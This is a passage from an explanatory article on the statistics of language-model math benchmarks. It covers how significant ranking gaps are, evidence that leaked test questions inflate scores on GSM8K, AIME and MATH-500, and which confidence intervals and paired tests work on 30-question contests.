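| GPT-4 over Llama 3 70B | 1.5 points | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3 405B over GPT-4 | 2.2 points | 0.0036 |
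| GPT-4o over Llama 3 405B | 1.8 points | 0.0036 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

Three of the eight gaps fail, which Chandrahas summarises as a third of the ranking's steps. They fail narrowly, and probably only because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. Without those answers, Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as unrelated, and therefore calls the count an upper bound.

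The bound is probably far too high. If the correlation between two models' answers were just 0.2, below the usual range Anthropic reports, the paired standard errors would be small enough for all three gaps to be significant. With the full data, all eight steps in the ranking might well be significant. However, the Llama report's table doesn't make clear whether the nine scores came from the same set-up.

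MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to separate models that are a point apart. If the test had only 500 questions and the scores stayed the same, only the gaps of 6.2 and 5.7 points would be statistically significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Extra runs make the order of adjacent models more consistent on smaller tests. In the experiment by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues with 105 mathematics problems, the ranking from one run reversed some pairs of models relative to the ranking from three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the three-run ranking includes the same two runs.

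### What authors print in 2026

Some recent papers on training methods report AIME results much more carefully. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *STEPS*, tested a way of guiding a model's reinforcement learning at selected steps of its reasoning. They sampled 16 answers to each AIME question and computed intervals by bootstrap, which means redrawing the questions at random many times to see how much the average changes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, the standard method they used for comparison, scored 77.08% on AIME 2024 (95% interval 62.71% to 89.38%) and 68.96% on AIME 2025 (54.58% to 82.08%).

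Their own method scored 80.21% and 73.54% on the two tests. They write that they avoid treating such gaps alone as significant, because each test has only 30 problems. They rely instead on the average over five benchmarks, where the gain was 2.76 points with a paired interval from 0.41 to 4.91.

AIME still strongly influences that average because every benchmark has equal weight. One AIME problem counts as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems, and the two AIME tests account for more than half of the 2.76 points.

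The paper also leaves intervals out of its most prominent claims. In a version of the method that uses fewer resources, the model being trained marks its own important reasoning steps. The abstract reports a gain of 1.90 points for this version without an interval. An appendix gives the interval as −0.25 to 3.75, which includes zero.

Other papers still report scores without intervals. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares a new set of training data with three public ones in its main table. The model trained on the new data scored 10.19% on AIME 2026, second to 11.98% for a rival. The table marks these as the second-best and best results, but they differ by only about half a question.

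The AIME ranking hardly affects the paper's main conclusion. The new data came first on all five other tests, by 3 to 10 points, and without AIME its average is 53.0%, against 46.9% for the best rival. The main effect of an interval on the AIME score would be to stop readers from taking the second place seriously.

Using more questions also reduces the noise. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, evaluated their models on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, a total of 90 questions. For a model that scores 50% in one run, pooling the three years would narrow the interval from 18 points either side to about 10. But the older questions have been online longer, so pooling may also increase the bias from leaks.

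Tools for repeated evaluation are also becoming easier to find. *ReasonBENCH* offers an open-source library that runs reasoning methods several times and reports confidence intervals for quality and cost. Its developers used it to compare ten common reasoning strategies on six benchmarks and warn that single runs can make comparisons misleading.

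## What happens to scores on fresh questions?

The most direct way to measure how much leaked questions inflate a score is to write new questions of the same kind, give both sets to the same models and compare the results. If the old questions have leaked, the models should score lower on the new ones.

Scores can also fall because the new questions are harder, or because a model was lucky with the old ones. The two sets contain different questions, so a paired comparison is impossible and the standard error of the drop includes sampling error from both tests:

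standard error = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For a model that scores about 80% in a single run, a drop of 3 points between two tests of 1,200 to 1,300 questions is statistically significant. Between two years of AIME, the drop would need to be 20 points.

### A newly written match for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a replacement set of 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI paid people to write. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples, aimed for a set number of solution steps and were not allowed to use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for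 which the answers differed. The project cost about $180,000.

The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, which the team checked in several ways. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, that difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so GSM1k could be slightly harder or slightly easier. The team also tested models released before GSM8K existed, but their scores were too low to be of much use. GPT-2 XL, for example, solved less than 1% of either test.

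The table shows eight of the 63 models, which the team tested between April and July 2024. A negative drop means the model did better on the new questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | In standard errors | Drop with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
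| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

Of the 63 models, 17 scored significantly lower on GSM1k and two scored significantly higher. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction, so some of the drops are real. It is harder to say which ones. After a Bonferroni correction for 63 comparisons, only Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B Instruct still pass, and two others narrowly miss. (The paper's p-values are half as large as they should be, because they are one-sided although the paper calls them two-tailed.)

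Harder questions are unlikely to explain why some models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, because they should have lowered the strong models' scores too. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on GSM1k, and GPT-4o did about equally well on both.

The choice of prompt affects the results more. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. With examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, only five of the 17 models still dropped significantly. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other, probably because the grading program missed correct answers in an unexpected format. It scored 3.1 points higher on the new questions than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the other. Estimating inflation for a single model therefore requires more than one prompt.

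Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, for example, had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions reached the model through this grader. Other developers may have trained on very similar problems or kept whichever version of a model did best on the test. GSM1k measures the combined effect of these practices, so a drop can reveal an inflated score without proving that any questions leaked.

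Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still answered half of GSM1k correctly.

### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

AIME's organisers write new questions every year, so researchers don't have to. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using students' results to adjust for difficulty.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts. QwQ-Preview-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, a less famous contest, the gaps between 2024 and 2025 were much smaller.

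With four runs of each paper, a typical model's excess must reach about 19 points to be significant, so most of these gaps are inconclusive on their own. The 2024 questions may also have suited language models better than they suited students, but that would have helped all the models. QwQ-Preview's excess is about four standard errors and at least 20 points larger than the typical excess of models tested on the same two papers. Luck and question difficulty don't explain this well, so it is the clearest evidence of contamination in the comparison.

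A model can also score lower on new questions because it fails to finish its answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one reasoning model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones.

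| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a conclusion | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct when it did | 90.3% | 100% |
| Correct when it did not | 6.6% | 0% |
| Overall score | 58.5% | 36.7% |

The paper attributes the drop to harder or less familiar problems. It offers memorisation as a possible explanation only for the 6.6% of unfinished attempts that still produced the right answer, which contribute about 2.5 points to the old score. It says this effect disappears on the new problems, but there were only 19 unfinished attempts on AIME 2025. Even if the old rate of 6.6% still held, there would be about a 27% chance that all 19 were wrong.

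The explanation also assumes that memory can't help a model finish. A model that half remembers a solution may finish sooner, so leaks could explain part of the higher completion rate on old problems. And a paper from 2025 is harder than many from the 1980s, so the overall drop of 22 points is a poor measure of score inflation.

### Has AIME 2025 leaked in turn?

AIME 2025 was a fresh test only for models trained before February 2025. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for inflation in later models by predicting each model's AIME 2025 score from its MATH-500 score. It converts both scores to log-odds and fits

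log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after the contest, otherwise 0)

If later models had learned the AIME 2025 answers, they would score higher on that test than their MATH-500 results predict, and γ would be positive. Across 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). According to the paper, there is no clear sign of inflation overall, though a modest amount remains possible.

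Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Developers have put much more effort into contest mathematics since early 2025, which could raise AIME scores relative to the easier MATH-500 even if no questions had leaked. The test also measures an average shift, so it could miss a few badly affected models. Anthropic found AIME 2025 material in the training data of at least one later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

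### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete a test question word for word from its beginning. One prompt was just "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the original question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

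The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B recited the rest of 273 questions after being shown only part of each, so sampling error is irrelevant. The AIME result is weaker, with six questions out of 30 recited against none, but chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The same base model's training gains on AIME 2024 largely failed to appear on AIME 2025.

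Given only the first 60% of each question's text, the model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench, a newer test.

A year later, *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) checked how often this kind of test raises a false alarm. Anand gave seven open models questions from AIME 2025 and 2026, which most of the models could not have seen in training. With 40% or 60% of the question shown, no model completed any question exactly. With 80% shown, they completed 8.6%, because many AIME questions end with a predictable phrase such as "Find m+n". On AIME 2026 alone, which is newer than all seven models, they completed 6.2%. Wu and colleagues' 60% results are therefore good evidence of memorisation. Their 80% results are less reliable, and even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 with 80% shown.

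Short endings cause false alarms on MATH-500 too. Using a looser standard that accepts close matches, Anand found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of questions with at most eight words missing and 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. To allow for predictable endings, Anand then counted only the questions that a model completed and models from other families could not. This left about 11% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and less than 2% for each of the models from other families.

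Those other models include two that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math models further on solutions from its R1 model. Both recited almost nothing, although at least one was made from the same model that completed more than half of MATH-500 in Wu and colleagues' tests. They may still benefit from having seen the questions even if they no longer remember the wording, so a model that can't recite a test may still have an inflated score on it.

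A model can also encounter a question without remembering it. Anand searched OLMo 2's public training data for 15-word passages from the middle of MATH-500 problems and found matches for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. The completion results for its successor, Olmo 3, showed no link to which problems appeared in ordinary web text.

### Does memorising the questions explain the training gains?

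Wu and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning was helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it had already memorised. Other researchers had used it to raise the model's MATH-500 score even with random rewards, but the same procedure did little for Llama.

They tested this on new arithmetic problems, which a program generated by combining random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it much worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explain the gains on MATH-500.

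The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't rule out others. The new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, very different from contest problems, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of scoring them right or wrong. A method could work on one kind of problem and not the other even if neither had leaked.

Formatting also accounts for part of the original gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when the evaluators put each question in the model's official chat format, and training with random rewards mostly restored the score it had reached without that format. Using the score without the format as the baseline would have been fairer and shown a much smaller gain.

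None of these experiments measures how many points memorisation adds to Qwen's MATH-500 score, because a model may recite a question that it could have solved anyway.

### Altered versions of MATH problems

Changing an old problem slightly gives a more direct estimate, because each new question can be compared with an original of known difficulty. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had 12 PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant changes a detail, usually a number, but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant looks just as similar to the original but requires a different, more difficult method. Both variants have different answers from the original, so a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong.

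Of the original problems, 164 came from the MATH training set and 115 from the test set. Developers are free to train on the training problems, so that group shows how exposure affects scores. The last two columns give each group's change in score from the original to the simple variant.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Simple change, training set | Simple change, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
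| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | −9.1 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | −25.0 | +2.6 |

Across the 18 models, the simple change lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points on problems from the training set and 0.1 points on problems from the test set. The most extreme case was MetaMath-13B, which solved 32% of the original training problems and 7% of their simple variants, so most of its success on the originals came from having seen them.

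The near-zero average change on the test set suggests that leaks had not inflated MATH scores much for these models, which mostly date from 2024. The results for individual models are too noisy to support further conclusions. Their changes vary by about 4 points around the average, which is what chance would produce if the new version changed whether a model answered correctly on one question in six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 7 points amounts to eight questions, and Qwen's loss of 4.3 points amounts to five.

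Qwen's result has an uncertainty of roughly 7 or 8 points either way, so it is compatible with anything from no inflation to about 12 points. It is still informative because related models could reproduce much of MATH-500 from memory, and the result is hard to reconcile with Qwen having solved most of these problems from memory alone.

Scores on simple variants can still be inflated, because a model that has memorised the steps of a solution can repeat them with new numbers. Huang and colleagues wrote the hard variants to expose this kind of memorisation.

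Nearly all the models' scores fell by far more than sampling error on the hard variants, but those variants are harder by design, so the drop doesn't show that the original scores were inflated. The abstract's figure for o1-mini, a loss of 16.49 points, is measured from the simple variants rather than the originals. The models' errors are more informative than the size of the drop. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting together, which is 1/12. The hard variant also requires the middle person to present second, which makes the probability 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the new condition and answered 1/12.

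Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to this sort of memorisation. With so few errors, the percentages are rough. Students who have practised a standard problem make the same mistake, and it need not involve a leak. The hard variants test whether a model detects that a familiar problem has changed, which is a useful skill but different from solving the original.

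### Reworded and damaged questions

Lower scores on reworded questions are also hard to interpret, even when the answers stay the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that six models scored an average of 7.0 points lower on reworded questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. The paper attributes the drops to familiarity with the original wording. But legal and ethical questions often depend on exact phrasing, so rewording them may also make them less clear. The paper also ranks science and technology as the most contaminated category and the humanities as the least, which doesn't fit well with the largest drops being in law and ethics.

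Song and colleagues found gains when copies of a model damaged the questions before another copy answered them. These gains are also hard to attribute to memorization.

If 16 of the 100 answers change between the full and damaged versions, a gain has to be about 8 points to be significant. The comparison is also slightly uneven because one copy passes on the full question while several pass on the damaged versions. Having several copies pass on the full question would show how much of the gain comes from the extra copies.

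### Do models keep their order?

Inflation changes a ranking only if it helps a weaker model more than a stronger one, by more than the real gap between them. The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, while scores on GSM8K ranged from under 1% to 93%, so the overall order could hardly change. Even among the 11 models that scored above 85% on GSM8K, the rank correlation between the two tests was about 0.94.

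However, a single model's standing can change a lot. Math-Shepherd ranked 12th of 63 on the old questions (GSM8K) and 20th on the new ones (GSM1k). Its 2.4-point lead over Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K was not significant, but it trailed by a clearly significant 7 points on GSM1k.

The models' ranking also changed little on the hard variants of the MATH problems. Scores fell by up to 32 points, but the rank correlation between scores on the original problems and the hard variants was about 0.97 for the 18 models. These results agree with Hardt's argument that rankings carry over better than scores, at least when the models differ widely in ability.

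Model rankings are also broadly similar across new contests. Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.8 between the 2025 editions of AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run at Carnegie Mellon University, but across models of very different strength. Among the 12 leading models in their main table, the correlation between AIME and CMIMC is only about 0.6. For example, GLM 4.5 came second on AIME with 93.3% and ninth on CMIMC with 71.3%. Sampling error is enough to reorder models this close together, so a change of order between an old test and a new one wouldn't prove that any of them had benefited from leaked questions.

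Forecasting is a counterexample. A model may already know the outcome of an event that happened before the model's training data ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were more accurate on questions about such events, by up to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing these questions changed the ranking substantially (its correlation with the original ranking was 0.53) and cut the advantage of commercial cloud models over local models from 35.8% to 8.9%.

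A model's training data may include the outcome of a forecasting question, which is enough to answer it. Some models have more recent training data than others, so these leaks can change the ranking. Leaks in mathematics affect the ranking less because strong models can solve most of the leaked questions anyway, but they could still change it if one developer had trained on the answers and its closest rivals had not.

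### Do stronger models show smaller gaps?

In the 2024 results for GSM1k, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing, while several smaller models lost 4 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or that their developers may be better at removing test questions from the training data. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

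Strong models also have less room for inflation because their scores are already near 100%, and comparing odds instead of percentages partly corrects for this. Math-Shepherd's odds of solving a problem were 1.55 times as high on GSM8K as on GSM1k, while GPT-4o's were 1.03 times as high. So the limited room doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models, although GPT-4o's result is also compatible with a drop of about 2 points.

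Measured by odds, the hard MATH variants affected o1-mini, the stronger model, more than GPT-4o. Its odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 4.5, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4o. It lost fewer points (16, against 28 for GPT-4o) because it started near the top of the scale.

Two studies found little score inflation on more advanced mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared scores on university-level proof problems with and without online solutions, and found no significant advantage for those with solutions online. Some topics showed large gaps, but these came from very few problems. Complex analysis, for instance, had four problems with online solutions and two without. *EternalMath* (2026) turns research papers into questions and reports a negligible drop in scores on questions from papers published after the models' training data ended. Neither study could assign problems to the two groups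 at random, so a difference in difficulty could hide a small effect.

The latest models have also done well on questions that were only weeks or months old. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad held that March and 74% on research-level questions, mostly from papers published that year. Memorising old contest problems can't explain results like these, but it could still have added a few points to the model's score on an older test. When scores are this high, the leading models are often only a few points apart.

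## Which interval works with thirty questions?

Most of the intervals so far have been the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, known as the normal approximation or Wald interval. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Thirty right-or-wrong answers are too few for the bell curve to be a good approximation, particularly when a model gets nearly all of them right.

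A bell curve is symmetrical, but a model with a true solve rate of 97% can score at most 3 percentage points above that rate and much further below it. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed score p̂, so a lucky high score gets an interval that is both too high and too narrow.

Perfect scores do occur. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists MathArena's results as of September 2026, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026 at high-effort settings.

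### Thirty out of thirty

Suppose a model answers each of the 30 questions once and gets them all right. The usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the model can never fail a question of this kind.

The Wilson interval keeps every true solve rate p that is compatible with the score, and calculates the standard error from p instead of from the score. For a perfect score, p is compatible if

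1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/30 )

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≥ 30/(30 + 1.96²), or 88.6%. For any score, with z = 1.96, the interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the solve rate at which a model would get the observed score or higher only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a model would get that score or lower only 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score on thirty questions, the lower end is the solve rate p for which p³⁰ = 0.025, or 88.4%.

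A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior treats all solve rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After k right answers out of n, the solve rate has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For a score of 30 out of 30, the lower end is the value of p for which p³¹ = 0.025, or 88.8%.

| Right out of 30 | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
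|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.1% to 67.9% | 33.2% to 66.8% | 31.3% to 68.7% | 33.1% to 66.9% |
| 24 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% | 61.4% to 92.3% | 62.5% to 90.4% |
| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 82.8% to 99.9% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The methods give nearly the same interval at a score of 50% and differ more as the score rises. When a model misses one of the thirty questions, the lower end of the usual interval is about 7 points too high.

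A perfect score on MathArena comes from four runs of the 30 questions, or 120 right answers out of 120. The Clopper-Pearson lower end rises to 97.0% when estimating the average on these 30 questions, because all 120 answers count. It stays at 88.4% when estimating the average on a larger pool of questions, because the extra runs may only repeat the first.

### How often each interval is right

A model with a 95% solve rate on every question gets a perfect score in 21% of runs, and the usual 95% interval then misses the true rate. Over all runs, that interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it 94% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson 98%. Clopper-Pearson is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is often wider than necessary.

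Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the methods over the whole range of ability in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true solve rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The same assumptions imply coverage of about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with ten and 50% with three.

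Most of the shortfall at 30 questions comes from scores of 0% and 100%, which produce intervals with no width. In this simulation all 31 possible scores are equally likely, so this happens in about two tests in 31.

Coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every test size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model. The Bayesian interval had an advantage because the simulation drew the solve rates from the same distribution as the interval's prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When the researchers drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual formula.

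Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used less favourable solve rates, with seven of the 12 within 10 points of 0% or 100%. Arawjo also drew small tests at random from real benchmark results and checked whether the intervals contained the score on the full benchmark.

| Questions | Usual formula, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Usual formula, real results | Wilson, real results |
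|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The usual formula did noticeably better on the real results, and it was about right with 100 questions. Those figures average over models and benchmarks, many of them far from saturated, so they don't apply to a model near the top of the AIME table.

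Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem, because if a model got every question right, every redrawn test is perfect too. In Arawjo's simulations with 30 questions, the simple bootstrap's interval contained the true rate 79.7% of the time, no better than the usual formula. Ye found that a simple bootstrap also fell short in 41 of 135 simulated settings with fixed questions.

### When the usual formula is good enough

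The assumptions of the normal approximation arguably hold well enough on most benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is appropriate for tests with thousands of questions. For a score of 80% on MATH-500, the normal interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points at each end.

They decline to name a size above which the formula is safe, since its accuracy also depends on the score. Suppose a model has a 99% solve rate on each of 500 questions. It makes about five mistakes per run, and the usual interval contains that true rate only about 87% of the time. The formula needs a reasonable number of wrong answers as well as right ones, so it can be as unreliable on a saturated test of 500 questions as on a small test.

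They also argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. A Wilson interval takes one line of code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it throughout because many of its measured rates are close to zero. A simpler relative, the Agresti-Coull interval, adds two right and two wrong answers to the results and then applies the usual formula. For 30 out of 30, it gives 86.2% to 102.0%, with the upper limit then capped at 100%.

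### Grouped questions and repeated answers

These formulas assume independent questions with one answer each. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests in which the questions come in groups and each group has its own solve rate. Neither the usual formula nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups did, but it again had the advantage of using the assumptions that generated the data.

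They knew of no ready-made alternative outside Bayesian statistics. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, provides one. It replaces n in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula with an effective number of questions:

n* = ( p̂(1 − p̂) / SE² ) × ( 1.96 / t )²

SE is the clustered standard error. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating SE from only a few groups. The multiplier is 2.09 for 20 groups and 2.05 for 30.

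Anglin tested this on a simulated text classifier that was right about 90% of the time, with texts grouped by writer. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, the adjusted Agresti-Coull interval had 94.7% coverage with the t correction and 93.0% without it. The usual formula's coverage was still inadequate after the same adjustment.

The method also suits repeated answers on AIME, because the answers to each question form a group. The standard error comes from the question averages, as Miller recommends, and the Wilson formula keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

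### Two models on the same thirty questions

The paired formula is also unreliable on small tests. Suppose two models get the same result on 26 of 30 AIME questions, and one model solves the remaining four while the other misses them. The 13.3-point lead is 2.1 standard errors by the paired formula, which counts as significant. But if the models were equally good, one of them would win all four disagreements one time in eight.

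McNemar's test makes this calculation directly. It ignores the questions on which the models agree and finds how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be among the rest if the models were equally accurate. For a split of four to none, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.125. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.063. A split of five to none has a mid-p value of 0.031, so on 30 questions with one answer each, the smallest lead that can be significant at the 5% level by the mid-p version is 16.7 points.

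Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with correlated results and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tested fell well short of their stated coverage on small tests. Their own method draws 10,000 combinations of the two models' solve rates and the correlation between their results. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the number of questions solved by both models, only the first, only the second, and neither.

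Arawjo found a simpler interval that does slightly better in the worst case, due to the statisticians Bonett and Price. It adds one question to each kind of disagreement. If only model A solved a questions and only model B solved b, then

A′ = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and B′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2)

interval = A′ − B′ ± 1.96 × √( ( A′ + B′ − (A′ − B′)² ) / (n + 2) )

For the split of four to none, this gives a lead of −1.9 to 26.9 points, which includes zero and agrees with McNemar's test. In the least favourable of Arawjo's simulated settings, the Bonett-Price interval had 91.7% coverage and the Bayesian interval 89.0%. The Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24.4% against 20.4%). Neither method would often detect a modest difference on a test this small.

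On larger benchmarks, the choice of method rarely matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four statistical tests to seven close pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and the tests agreed on six. On the seventh pair, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, which are nearly equal but fall on either side of the 0.05 threshold.

### Don't Pass@k

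Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian interval for evaluations with many answers per question. They give each question its own solve rate with a uniform prior. If a model answers question i correctly cᵢ times out of N, the estimate for that question is

mᵢ = (cᵢ + 1)/(N + 2)

The estimated score is the average of mᵢ over the M questions, and its variance is

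σ² = ( 1/M² ) × Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(N + 3)

The method also handles partial credit and other kinds of grades, with a separate weight for each grade.

When models have the same number of questions and answers, ranking them by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. If a is the average accuracy, the estimate is (N·a + 1)/(N + 2), which increases linearly with a.

The interval is for the average solve rate on the questions in the test, so it covers only run noise. σ falls to zero with unlimited answers, even if there are only 30 questions. In the earlier example of a model that averages 76.7% over 64 runs, the interval is about ±1.1 points, close to the ±1 for a fixed test and much narrower than the ±13 for a larger pool of questions.

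With few answers, the estimate itself can also be misleading. If a model answers every AIME question correctly in all four runs, mᵢ = 5/6 for every question, so the estimated score is 83.3% with an interval from 78.3% to 88.4%. This happens because the uniform prior is weak for any one question but strong for the average: the average of 30 independent uniform solve rates has a 95% chance of lying between 40% and 60%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the plain average and multiplying σ by (N + 2)/N.

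Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times on four math contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025). They treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as correct and checked how soon fewer runs reproduced it. With ten runs, the rank agreement (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.9 on all four contests. Among 11 of the models, the order by average accuracy settled after about 27 runs on BrUMO and 44 on HMMT, while the best pass@k rankings took about 49 and 70 runs, respectively. On AIME 2025, even the order by average accuracy often hadn't settled after 80 runs.

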